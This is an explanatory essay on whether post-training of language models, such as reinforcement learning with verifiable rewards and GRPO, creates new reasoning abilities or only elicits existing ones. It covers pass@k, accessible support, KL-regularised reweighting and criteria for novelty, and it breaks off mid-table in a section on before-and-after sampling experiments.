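# Does post-training give language models new reasoning ability, and what would count as going beyond a learned distribution?

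## How reasoning models are trained, and the claim in dispute

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words long, before it gives an answer. Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it further, largely on problems whose answers a program can check. This later stage, called post-training, greatly raises scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about where the gain comes from. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the training teaches a model new ways to reason or helps it make better use of those it already has.

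The elicitation view holds that post-training only makes a model more likely to produce outputs it could already produce in practice. The creation view holds that post-training can give a model abilities it did not have in practice before. The conditional view holds that either can happen, depending on what the model can do when post-training starts and how developers set it up. All three views compare a model with its own earlier version. Whether a model can exceed the people whose text it learned from is a separate question, since a model could do either without the other.

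### A model as a probability distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

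p(response | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A model is therefore a probability distribution over whole texts. Each response is a new random draw, so the same question usually gets a different response each time. For any given problem, the model's success probability p is the total probability of all responses that end in a correct answer. Further training changes the model's parameters, which shifts probability from some texts to others.

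### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer takes a very large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives more probability to each token that actually comes next. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text, but it has not been trained to follow instructions or to reason.

Mid-training keeps the same next-token objective but changes the data. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe a mixture of good general text, mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and instructions. For its Llama 3 models, Meta gave 30% of the weight to new datasets and 70% to the usual pre-training mixture. Other language models write much of the new material. For OLMo 2, an open model, the specialised data at this stage were mostly synthetic. The stage has no agreed boundaries, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining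 and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pre-training and post-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) says the term reportedly came from an OpenAI job description of mid-2024. *ReMiT* (2026) describes mid-training as a natural window for adding reasoning ability before post-training begins.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Training sets range from a thousand examples to the 776,000 mathematical ones in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an early paper on reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Distillation is fine-tuning on responses from another model, usually a stronger one. The model being trained, called the student, may then learn from solutions it would hardly ever have produced itself.

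In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples its own answers, a program checks them against a known solution or a set of software tests, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Instead of example responses, training supplies a verdict of right or wrong on each attempt. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR for the last stage of an open training recipe, after SFT and tuning on preferences between answers.

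Developers can repeat these stages and change their order. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. For the main model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company began with SFT on thousands of examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again and finished with more reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model from the first two stages generated about 600,000 reasoning examples for the second round of fine-tuning, which restarted from the base model, so DeepSeek-R1 is partly distilled from its own predecessor.

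A training run's starting model is the model it begins from. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model, while the last reinforcement-learning run of DeepSeek-R1 started from a model already trained on the outputs of earlier reinforcement learning.

### One step of reinforcement learning

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train many of the models in this dispute. Older methods needed a second network, often as large as the model being trained, to estimate how well the model would do on a problem. GRPO replaces that estimate with the model's average score over several attempts at the problem.

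Take one problem and sample eight rollouts, a rollout being one complete response. A checker gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Suppose two are correct. The group average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. GRPO computes for each rollout an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of tokens in correct rollouts and lowers the probability of tokens in wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive step. The next round of sampling uses the updated model.

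Two mechanisms limit how far an update can move the model. The KL penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one round. With the common limit of 20%, a token at probability 0.01 can rise to about 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argued that this cap on rare tokens holds back exploration, so it raised the upper limit and also dropped the KL penalty. The clipping limit resets each round, so a rare token that keeps earning reward can still become common.

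DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, using 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, the model's share of correct single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update except whatever the KL penalty adds. The same happens when all eight are correct. Some recipes also reward correct formatting, so rewards can differ within an all-wrong group, but these differences carry no information about how to solve the problem. *DAPO* discards both kinds of group and samples more problems until the batch is full. Its AIME score rose from 42% to 50% with this filter, the largest single gain among its changes. *Reinforce-Ada*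 (2025) argues that a fixed group size almost guarantees losing hard problems and concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of samples needed for a group to contain both a success and a failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That is about 10 samples when p is 10%, and about 1,000 when p is 0.1%. A hard problem can become easier before the model first solves it, because training on other problems changes the same parameters. How much this helps is one of the points in dispute.

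### pass@k

The usual measure in this dispute is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem with success probability p, and independent samples,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers have to estimate p. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adopted pass@k from earlier work on program generation and supplied the standard estimator. Researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer in 200 samples, the estimate of pass@100 is 50%. Putting p = 1/200 into the simpler formula gives 39%, which shows the bias that the estimator removes. The paper's model, Codex, was trained on public code and solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2%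 with 100.

Consider a problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts:

| Samples | Chance of at least one correct answer | Where this number of samples occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | pass@1 |
| 8 | 0.8% | one training group in Yue and colleagues' comparison of algorithms |
| 16 | 1.6% | one training group in *DeepSeek-R1* and *DAPO* |
| 64 | 6.2% | one training group in *DeepSeekMath* |
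| 256 | 23% | pass@256 |
| 1,024 | 64% | pass@1024 |

If a model has a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, an evaluator who draws 1,024 samples will probably find a correct answer. A training group of eight samples will probably contain none, and it would take about 125 such groups on average to produce one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its training questions about 1.6 times, with about 26 rollouts per question in total. If the chance of success stayed at 0.001 throughout, the probability that at least one of those rollouts was correct would be about 2.5%. A starting model can therefore be able to solve a problem by the evaluator's standard, even though reinforcement learning gains almost nothing from that problem directly.

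The measure can also rank two models differently at different values of k. On a test of two problems, for example, a starting model might solve the first with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.01. After training, it solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 15.5% to 45%, but its pass@256 is 50%, against about 96% for the starting model. The starting model overtakes the trained one at k = 8, the crossover. Such crossovers in real models are the main evidence for the elicitation view, but whether pass@k can support that view is disputed.

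### How the claim arose

The elicitation view grew out of work on chatbot style. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LaMA model on 1,000 selected prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges compared its replies with those of GPT-4, then the leading model, on 300 prompts and rated them equal or better in 43% of cases. The team took this as support for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. The test prompts came from an online forum and the team itself, and the judges reported which replies they preferred, so the results provide reasonable evidence about format but little about whether training can bring a model to solve mathematics that was out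 of its reach.

The hypothesis also lacked precise definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities", as *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out. Some supporters cited how few examples a model needs, others how few parameters must change, and others what prompting alone can do. The paper instead proposes a definition from algorithmic information theory.

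DeepSeek's researchers applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2024, in a short passage of *DeepSeekMath*. They compared their model before and after reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems. After training, the majority answer among K samples was correct more often, but pass@K did not improve. They wrote that the gain seemed to come from making correct responses more prominent "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". They added that this might be because they had used only questions from the fine-tuning stage and plain sampling. They tested only one model, which had already been instruction-tuned, and the rewards came from a learned scoring model.

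A year later DeepSeek was much more hopeful. In *DeepSeek-R1*, its researchers skipped SFT for R1-Zero because they hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit exploration, and that unrestricted reinforcement learning could better bring out new reasoning abilities. They described how the model came to check its own work and try alternative approaches during training. The gain on AIME is impressive, but it is a gain in pass@1, which would be expected under either view.

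Yue and colleagues then used large values of k to test whether RLVR yields "fundamentally transcending capacity", by which they meant that the trained model solves problems the base model cannot. They found that trained models did better at small k, while base models did better at large k. They left open whether much larger training runs would change the result.

The elicitation view appealed to practitioners for reasons that did not depend on pass@k. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a newsletter essay, rejects the word "superficial" but keeps the idea that post-training extracts and amplifies what is already in the base model. Its best argument is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can beat fine-tuning on millions of worked examples, which would be odd if the model were learning mathematics from scratch. I do not think the number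 of problems settles much, since the model can generate many rollouts for each one. The essay also concedes that post-training can teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

The answer matters for forecasting progress and for testing models. If the elicitation view is right, more reinforcement learning brings a model closer to a limit fixed by its earlier training, returns should shrink as it approaches that limit, and further progress depends on better base models. If the creation view is right, reinforcement learning can move the limit, and past gains from pre-training are a poor guide to the gains from more reinforcement learning. The answer also affects how well tests of an early version of a model can predict a later version's skills, whether dangerous or useful. Under the elicitation view, sampling the early version many times should reveal most of what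 later versions will do reliably. Under the creation view, a skill could be absent from all those samples and still appear after the next training run.

### Base models and starting models

Many studies call the model before reinforcement learning "the base", whatever training it has already had. Yue and colleagues started from pre-trained models for mathematics. For code, they followed common practice and started from models that were already fine-tuned, because reinforcement learning directly from a base model tends to be unstable on code. One of these was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

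The distilled model had already learned from solutions by a teacher trained with reinforcement learning. If another run of reinforcement learning doesn't let the distilled model solve any new problems, that result applies only to the additional run. It leaves open whether reinforcement learning gave the teacher abilities that the teacher's own base model lacked. Similarly, a model that improves on its fine-tuned starting point may have recovered something that fine-tuning had made rare, and only a comparison with the original base model could rule this out.

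Even a true pre-trained model may have been trained on such material. Tu and colleagues report that mid-training mixtures now include long worked reasoning, and that including instructions, even as only 1% of the training samples, reduces the need for later fine-tuning and makes reinforcement learning more effective. The *Interconnects* essay counts mid-training as part of post-training, while Tu and colleagues treat it as a separate stage. Two researchers can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a skill came from "the base model", because only one of them counts a model that has been through mid-training as a base model.

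## What could count as going beyond a learned distribution

Anyone who claims that a model has gone beyond a learned distribution must specify which distribution they mean and what puts an output beyond it. People in this dispute use at least five criteria, and the same result can meet one but not another.

### Three reference points

Researchers can compare an output with the starting model's distribution, with the text corpus from which the model learned that distribution, or with human knowledge. Human knowledge includes much that no corpus contains, because people don't write down most of what they know. A corpus can also contain something that nobody knows, for example when two papers together imply a result and no one has read both.

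The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a similar distinction for people in *Creativity in a Nutshell*. She calls an idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and H-creative (for "historical") if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example of P-creativity is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but it is still new to her. Boden adds that the girl would deserve less credit if an adult had already brought the key ideas into the conversation. Training text can give a model the same kind of hint, so the corpus has to be a separate reference point.

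*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes BACON, a family of programs begun in the 1970s. Researchers gave the programs measurements that scientists had made centuries earlier, and the programs found Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law. The programs went beyond the data they were given by working out these laws, but they did not go beyond what physicists had long known.

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, derived a new formula in theoretical physics by finding a pattern in simplified expressions and proposing a general form. If the formula is new, it goes beyond both the corpus and human knowledge. But the model may already have been able to produce it before post-training, and only repeated sampling from that earlier version could test this.

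### Strict support

By the strictest criterion, a trained model goes beyond its starting model only if it produces an output that the starting model gave a probability of exactly zero. Such an output is outside the support of the starting model's distribution.

Hardly anything could meet this criterion. A language model first computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

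probability of a token = e^z / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a nonzero probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite response the generation rules allow therefore also has a nonzero probability.

A program that picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 writes a given 200-token proof with probability 10^−1000. That is above zero, so the proof is in the program's support, as is every other text of that length. An untrained language model with random parameters also has all of these texts in its support.

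However, a change of settings can easily meet the criterion. Many systems discard improbable tokens before sampling, for instance by keeping only the most probable ones that together make up 95% of the total probability. Discarded tokens then have a probability of zero, so turning off this filter lets the same model produce outputs that were impossible before. Turning off the filter would therefore count as going beyond the distribution, but not the first proof of a famous conjecture.

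Reinforcement learning can only redistribute probability within the strict support of its starting model. This is not evidence for the elicitation view, because it would be true even if reinforcement learning turned a model with random parameters into an expert mathematician.

### Accessible support

A more useful criterion asks what a model can produce in practice. Wu and colleagues define this for questions with checkable answers. Let s(x) be the model's success probability on question x, with the sampling settings held fixed. For a chosen threshold ε, the accessible questions are

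A(ε) = {x : s(x) > ε}

A trained model goes beyond its starting model when its probability of answering a question correctly rises from below a threshold ε to above it. If ε is 1 in 1,000, a rise from one in a million to 12% counts, but a rise from 2% to 90% does not, even though it would raise a benchmark score far more.

Evaluators cannot observe s(x) directly. If they draw 8,192 responses and none is correct, they can be 95% confident that s(x) is below about 1 in 2,700. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 failures in a row.

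Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a related definition in *The Coverage Principle*, which compares a model with an ideal source of good responses. Suppose the ideal source writes a solution 10% of the time and the model writes it 0.01% of the time, a ratio of 1,000. The model covers that solution when N, the number of responses drawn from it, is 10,000, but not when N is 100. The coverage profile is the share of the ideal source's responses for which this ratio is at least N. They prove that best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the best, works if and only if this share is low. In general nobody can calculate the profile, because nobody knows the ideal source's probabilities. Distillation is an exception, since the teacher's probabilities may be available.

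Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use "accessible support" more broadly, to mean the set of behaviours a model can practically produce given limited sampling, search and optimisation, and a limit on how far training may move it from its starting point. Training that makes these behaviours more reliable is elicitation, and training that changes the set is creation. Under this test, SFT on solutions from a much stronger source can be creation, and reinforcement learning that stays close to its starting model can be elicitation.

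They describe four regimes. In the demonstration-covered regime, the model already produces the behaviour regularly and the training examples show it clearly. Teaching a model to put its answer in a box would usually belong here.

In the tail regime, the behaviour is rare in single attempts but appears in a large sample. Li and Liu model reinforcement learning as a trade-off between reward and a KL penalty of weight β. In the ideal solution, training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the one correct response starts at a probability of 0.1% and earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0, its probability rises to about 13% with β at 0.2 and about 96% with β at 0.1. Li and Liu class this as elicitation because the starting model already produced the response, even though halving β can make a new skill seem to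 appear suddenly.

The third regime covers behaviours behind a barrier, where the model has to get through a series of improbable steps. If a solution needs five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it completes the solution once in 100,000 attempts on average. If a program can check each step and keep the correct ones, the model needs about 10 attempts per step, or 50 in all. Search, rewards for intermediate steps and outside tools can all help in this way. Li and Liu call these gains discovery because the gains depend on a change in how the model generates its attempts.

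In the unsupported regime, the starting model gives the behaviour zero probability. If the demonstrations don't contain it either, training has nothing to strengthen. Taken literally, this regime is almost empty, because a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Li and Liu mostly use "unsupported" more loosely, for behaviour the current model cannot reach with the current budget and training process.

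Accessible support depends on the number of samples allowed per problem, so a single threshold does not mark a difference in kind. On one set of dice problems, Wu and colleagues' starting model solved 36% with 256 samples per problem and all of them with 8,192. An evaluator who stopped at 256 could have mistakenly credited later training with a new ability on the other 64%.

Simple reweighting can also move a question across the threshold. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 10,000 attempts, and training makes every correct response 10,000 times more likely relative to the wrong ones. The success rate rises to 50%. Wu and colleagues prove that this kind of update keeps the correct responses in the same proportions to each other, so no new solution appears. Yet with ε at 1 in 1,000, the question has become accessible, so the update has expanded what the model can do while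 only reweighting existing solutions.

Li and Liu's distinction between tails and barriers has a similar weakness. A chain of five 10% steps is a response with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a large enough sample will contain it. The two cases differ more clearly in how the number of attempts grows with the length of the chain. With ten such steps, sampling whole solutions takes 10 billion attempts on average, while sampling and checking one step at a time takes about 100. The number of attempts grows exponentially with length for whole solutions but only linearly for checked steps. No realistic increase in sampling can keep up with that exponential growth as chains get longer, so this is the closest that accessible support comes to a difference in kind.

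The threshold is therefore a convention, and a claim about accessible support means little without a stated sampling budget. A result that holds for every budget from 100 to 100,000 samples is much better evidence of a new ability than one that disappears when the evaluator draws a few thousand more samples.

### New combinations of known skills

A model might also go beyond what it learned by combining skills it already has in a way it did not manage before. Researchers call each of these skills a primitive and test it on its own before testing the combination.

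Suppose a model can reverse a word and can move every letter one place along the alphabet, but fails to do one after the other. If training on other pairs of operations enables it to combine these two, it meets the criterion. A model that multiplies two twelve-digit numbers that appear nowhere in its corpus does not meet it, because the model is applying a familiar procedure to new numbers.

New combinations are easy to produce. With 100 skills, there are 10^20 different ten-step sequences, and no corpus contains more than a tiny fraction of them. Boden compares random combination to shaking marbles in a bag, and argues that a creative combination needs some intelligible link between its parts. In her 2009 article, she judged this kind of creativity the hardest for computers because finding good links takes vast knowledge of the world. She was writing before large language models, which learn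 many such links from text, so this part of her argument is probably out of date. For reasoning problems, a checker can also help select combinations by rejecting those that give a wrong answer.

The criterion's main weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as one skill. If each rule of inference is a skill, every proof is a combination of known skills, but if "solving geometry problems" is one skill, a model can learn a great deal of geometry without combining skills.

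A model that gets better at individual steps can also appear to have gotten better at combining them. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 12% of the time, even though it has only become more reliable at each step. A fair test would therefore measure the steps separately and calculate how often the model should solve the whole problem. A success rate of 60%, rather than the 12% explained by better steps alone, would suggest that the model had also learned something about combining the steps. The OMEGA mathematics benchmark includes tests that combine skills in this way.

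### A new method or concept

Accessible support counts correct answers, however the model reached them. It doesn't distinguish between a model that sums the numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them in turn and one that multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Many people would say that a model has gone beyond its training only if it finds a new method.

Boden gives the best-known account of this difference. She distinguishes three kinds of creativity:

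- Combinational creativity makes unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, such as sleep and knitting. The result is surprising because it is unlikely, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning a horse race.
- Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within a conceptual space, which is a structured style of thinking such as chess, the sonnet or a theory in chemistry. The surprise is that the idea fits a familiar style although nobody had noticed it there.
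- Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can think things they could not have thought before. The surprise is that the idea had seemed impossible.

She compares a conceptual space to a road map. Exploring the space is like turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map, while transforming it is like adding new roads or moving the motorway.

By this criterion, a model goes beyond what it learned when it transforms a conceptual space. Boden's example from chemistry is August Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring. If chemists assume that organic molecules are basically strings of carbon atoms, a ring is impossible. Kekulé changed that assumption, which opened up the field of aromatic chemistry. BACON does not meet the criterion because its programmers told it to look for mathematical relationships and to try the simplest first, whereas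 Galileo and his successors first had to ask whether mathematics could describe physical events at all.

Even a famous and surprising idea may not be transformational. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as exploratory because it followed the rules of the game. It counts relativity and non-Euclidean geometry as transformational.

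Whether Move 37 counts as exploration or transformation depends on which rules define the space. If the space includes all legal moves, the move is exploratory. If accepted principles of good play define the space, a strong move that breaks them might count as a transformation. Boden concedes that there is no clear line between the two, since even a trivial rule change allows something that was impossible before. Someone has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental.

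Franceschelli and Musolesi think current AI agents can combine and explore but cannot transform. Their main argument is that an agent chooses each action by sampling from a model of human language, and so stays within the limits of that language. They distinguish interpolation, which looks between known examples, and extrapolation, which looks past them, from "hyperpolation", which goes outside the dimensions the examples share. They class the GPT-5.2 formula as closer to extrapolation.

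I don't find this argument convincing, because it treats a conceptual space and a model's distribution as the same thing. The rules of a conceptual space exclude some ideas altogether, but a model gives almost any text some probability. A model has also learned from many conceptual spaces, and from accounts of how people changed them. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) describes a procedure in which a model first samples a changed set of rules for a problem and then samples a solution under those rules. Both samples come from the same model, so in principle a model can transform a conceptual space without leaving its own distribution. We would need experiments to learn whether it often finds a useful transformation. Franceschelli and Musolesi themselves call testing for transformational creativity an open and "potentially unsolvable" problem, so it is as hard to confirm that models can't do it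 as to show that they can.

An older version of the same objection is that a computer can only do what its program tells it to do. Boden replies that a program may contain rules for changing its own rules. Critics answer that those rules are fixed too, so nothing fundamentally new can arise. Boden's best counterexample comes from the University of Sussex, where researchers used an evolutionary program to design oscillator circuits in real hardware and got a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. Nobody had planned for a receiver, and the result depended on accidents such as the position of the monitor. The critics may therefore be right only about a closed program, one that receives nothing from its surroundings.

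### Performance above that of the authors

A model could also go beyond its training text by doing a task better than the people who wrote that text. It could meet this criterion without producing any new ideas.

Programs began to outdo their programmers long before language models, and Boden gives two examples. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to beat him in the 1950s. Harold Cohen, who wrote the painting program AARON, called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one, though this was only his own opinion. Writing a program is not quite the same as writing training data, so a chess model that learns only from the games of weaker players is a closer test. Whether a model has surpassed the people it learned from also depends on which people are meant. A model that writes proofs better than the average author in its corpus, but worse than the best ones, passes only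 if it is compared with the average.

A model can outperform every author it learned from even if everything it knows was known to at least one of them. On an exam that is half law and half chemistry, a lawyer might score 90% on the law questions and 20% on the chemistry questions, and a chemist might do the reverse, so each would score 55% overall. A model that has learned from both might score 80% on each half. It would then have a higher overall score than either person, although each would still beat it in their own field.

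A model can surpass the people who produced its training data without surpassing its starting model, and the reverse is also possible. Comparing a model with those people therefore cannot settle whether post-training gave it new abilities.

### Is the dispute only about words?

Because there are so many criteria for what counts as "new", people who disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities may simply mean different things by the word. Franceschelli and Musolesi say that opposite claims about creativity in AI typically arise because people do not agree on what creativity means or how to evaluate it.

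A thought experiment shows how far this is right. A model tries 50 puzzles 10,000 times each, and each puzzle takes 20 steps. It gets every kind of step right half the time and never solves a puzzle. After reinforcement learning on other puzzles, it gets each step right 90% of the time, and 12% of its attempts at the 50 puzzles succeed, using the same kinds of step as before. The people who wrote its training text can solve most of the 50 puzzles.

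| Criterion | What would count as going beyond | Does this result count? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict support | The starting model gave the solution a probability of exactly zero | No |
| Accessible support, with ε at 1 in 1,000 | Success rises from below ε to above it | Yes |
| New combinations | The model solves more puzzles than its success on single steps predicts | No |
| New method or concept | The solutions use a method the starting model did not use | No |
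| Performance above the authors | The model solves more puzzles than the authors do | No |

Two researchers could accept every number here and still disagree about whether the model has a new ability. One might point out that it now solves puzzles it could not solve before, while the other might say that it only performs familiar steps more reliably. They disagree about what "new ability" means, and could settle the matter by agreeing on a definition.

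But they could also disagree beforehand about what the experiment will show. Anyone who believes that post-training never makes an inaccessible puzzle accessible at this threshold must predict a success rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and a result of 12% would prove them wrong. Anyone who believes that training only improves single steps should expect about 12%, and would have trouble explaining 60%. If the trained model began to solve the puzzles with a three-step shortcut that the starting model never used, that would be evidence of a new method, even if its success rate stayed at 12%. These predictions can't all be correct, whichever definition we choose. The experiment can't test strict support, though, because no result could count against it.

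Li and Liu face a similar complaint for borrowing terms such as "energy" and "barrier" from physics. They reply that the terms are shorthand for how probability is distributed and what a limited budget can reach. This is a good defence if researchers measure those two things, rather than applying the labels only after seeing the result.

The best criterion depends on what one wants to know. A company that samples an early model to find out what a later version might do needs the accessible support criterion, with a sampling budget that matches its own tests. A mathematician who wants to know whether a proof is new has to compare it with human knowledge, however often the starting model would have produced it. The elicitation and creation views disagree about what the starting model could do in practice, so accessible support is the relevant criterion for deciding between them.

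## The case that post-training only surfaces and amplifies

The elicitation view rests on a mathematical result that the ideal outcome of a common kind of reward training is a reweighted copy of the starting model, and on experiments that sample models many times before and after training. The experiments suggest that real training runs also come fairly close to reweighting the starting model, at least for the small open models that researchers have studied most.

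### Reward training as reweighting

Suppose a developer trains a model to earn reward but also penalises it for moving away from a reference model p0, which is normally the starting model. For each question x, the ideal result is the distribution q over responses y that maximises

average reward under q − β × KL(q, p0)

The KL divergence is the average of log(q/p0) over responses drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as q concentrates on responses that are rare under p0. The weight β sets the price of moving away. The solution is

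q*(y|x) = p0(y|x) × e^(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where R(x,y) is the reward and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, use this formula to rewrite the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(q, q*). Z(x) doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when q equals q*.

If correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the formula multiplies the weight of every correct response by e^(1/β) and leaves the wrong ones alone. A success probability p therefore becomes

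p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, which is enough to make a one-in-a-thousand success routine but not a one-in-a-billion success.

| Success probability before training | After one run with β = 0.1 | After a second run that takes the first result as its reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 33% |

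Li and Liu use the same formula to work out when a rare response becomes more likely than a common one. This happens when the difference in reward, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio between their starting probabilities. If a wrong answer starts at 50% and the correct one at 0.1%, the ratio is 500 and its logarithm is about 6.2. If the correct answer's reward is higher by 1, dividing by β = 0.1 gives 10, which is enough to make it the more likely answer, but dividing by β = 0.2 gives only 5, which is not.

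A good argument for the elicitation view is that the reward contains no hint about how to solve the problem, so it can only amplify solutions that already have some probability. A large benchmark gain is also what one would expect if many correct solutions had a probability of around one in a thousand before post-training.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula requires a penalty, and many training recipes have none. With β = 0, every distribution that produces only correct responses is equally good, including one that puts all its probability on a solution the starting model would almost never have produced. The starting model still matters because training begins there and moves in small steps, but the formula no longer describes where training ends up.

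Even when there is a penalty, it is often tiny. A common coefficient is 0.001, which gives a multiplier of e^1000, or about 10^434, though algorithms such as GRPO rescale the rewards and so change the effective value. A multiplier of that size could make almost any solution the usual one. Developers can also reset the reference to the latest version of the model and continue training, as the last column of the table assumes. Two runs with β = 0.1 then have the same ideal result as one run with β = 0.05.

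In practice, the main limit is sampling. The formula assumes training can weigh every possible response, but a real run learns only from the responses it samples. Even if all 5.3 million rollouts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had gone to a single question with a success probability of one in a billion, the chance of getting even one correct response would have been about 0.5%. Ordinary sampling therefore can't reach the 33% in the table, whatever the penalty.

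Yue and colleagues make a similar point on their project website. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a correct answer, reinforcement learning might find one with millions of samples, but it is extremely unlikely to find one if the chance is 1 in 10 billion.

The formula also treats each question separately, so it ignores any help that practice on easier questions gives with harder ones. This transfer is the main reason the argument might not hold for reinforcement learning, and we can't work out how often it happens from mathematics alone. If it were common, trained models should solve many problems that their starting models fail even after a great many attempts.

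Under the formula, the new success probability is never lower than the old one, so ideal reweighting cannot reduce pass@k on any problem at any k. If a trained model solves fewer problems than its starting model at large k, something other than ideal reweighting must have caused the loss.

### Sampling models before and after training

Yue and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether trained models solve new problems. For mathematics, they compared four base models with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. The training questions came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models with strong results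 on AIME.

They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples, and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per response. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens likelier by dividing every token's score by 0.6 before the softmax. At each step, they kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. They drew 128 samples per problem for most benchmarks and 1,024 for AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two sets of competition problems.

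The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them, usually when k was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but fell behind as k increased.

The pattern also appeared in programming and visual reasoning. One model was an instruction-tuned Qwen model trained for 832 more steps on 12,000 programming problems. Another was an image-reading Qwen model trained on geometry problems with diagrams. Each solved more problems than its starting model when both had one attempt per problem, but fewer when both had many. The code result is especially useful because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

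To see what happens as training continues, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark and kept 821 others for testing. They used no KL penalty and sampled eight responses to each of 128 questions at each training step.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
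| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
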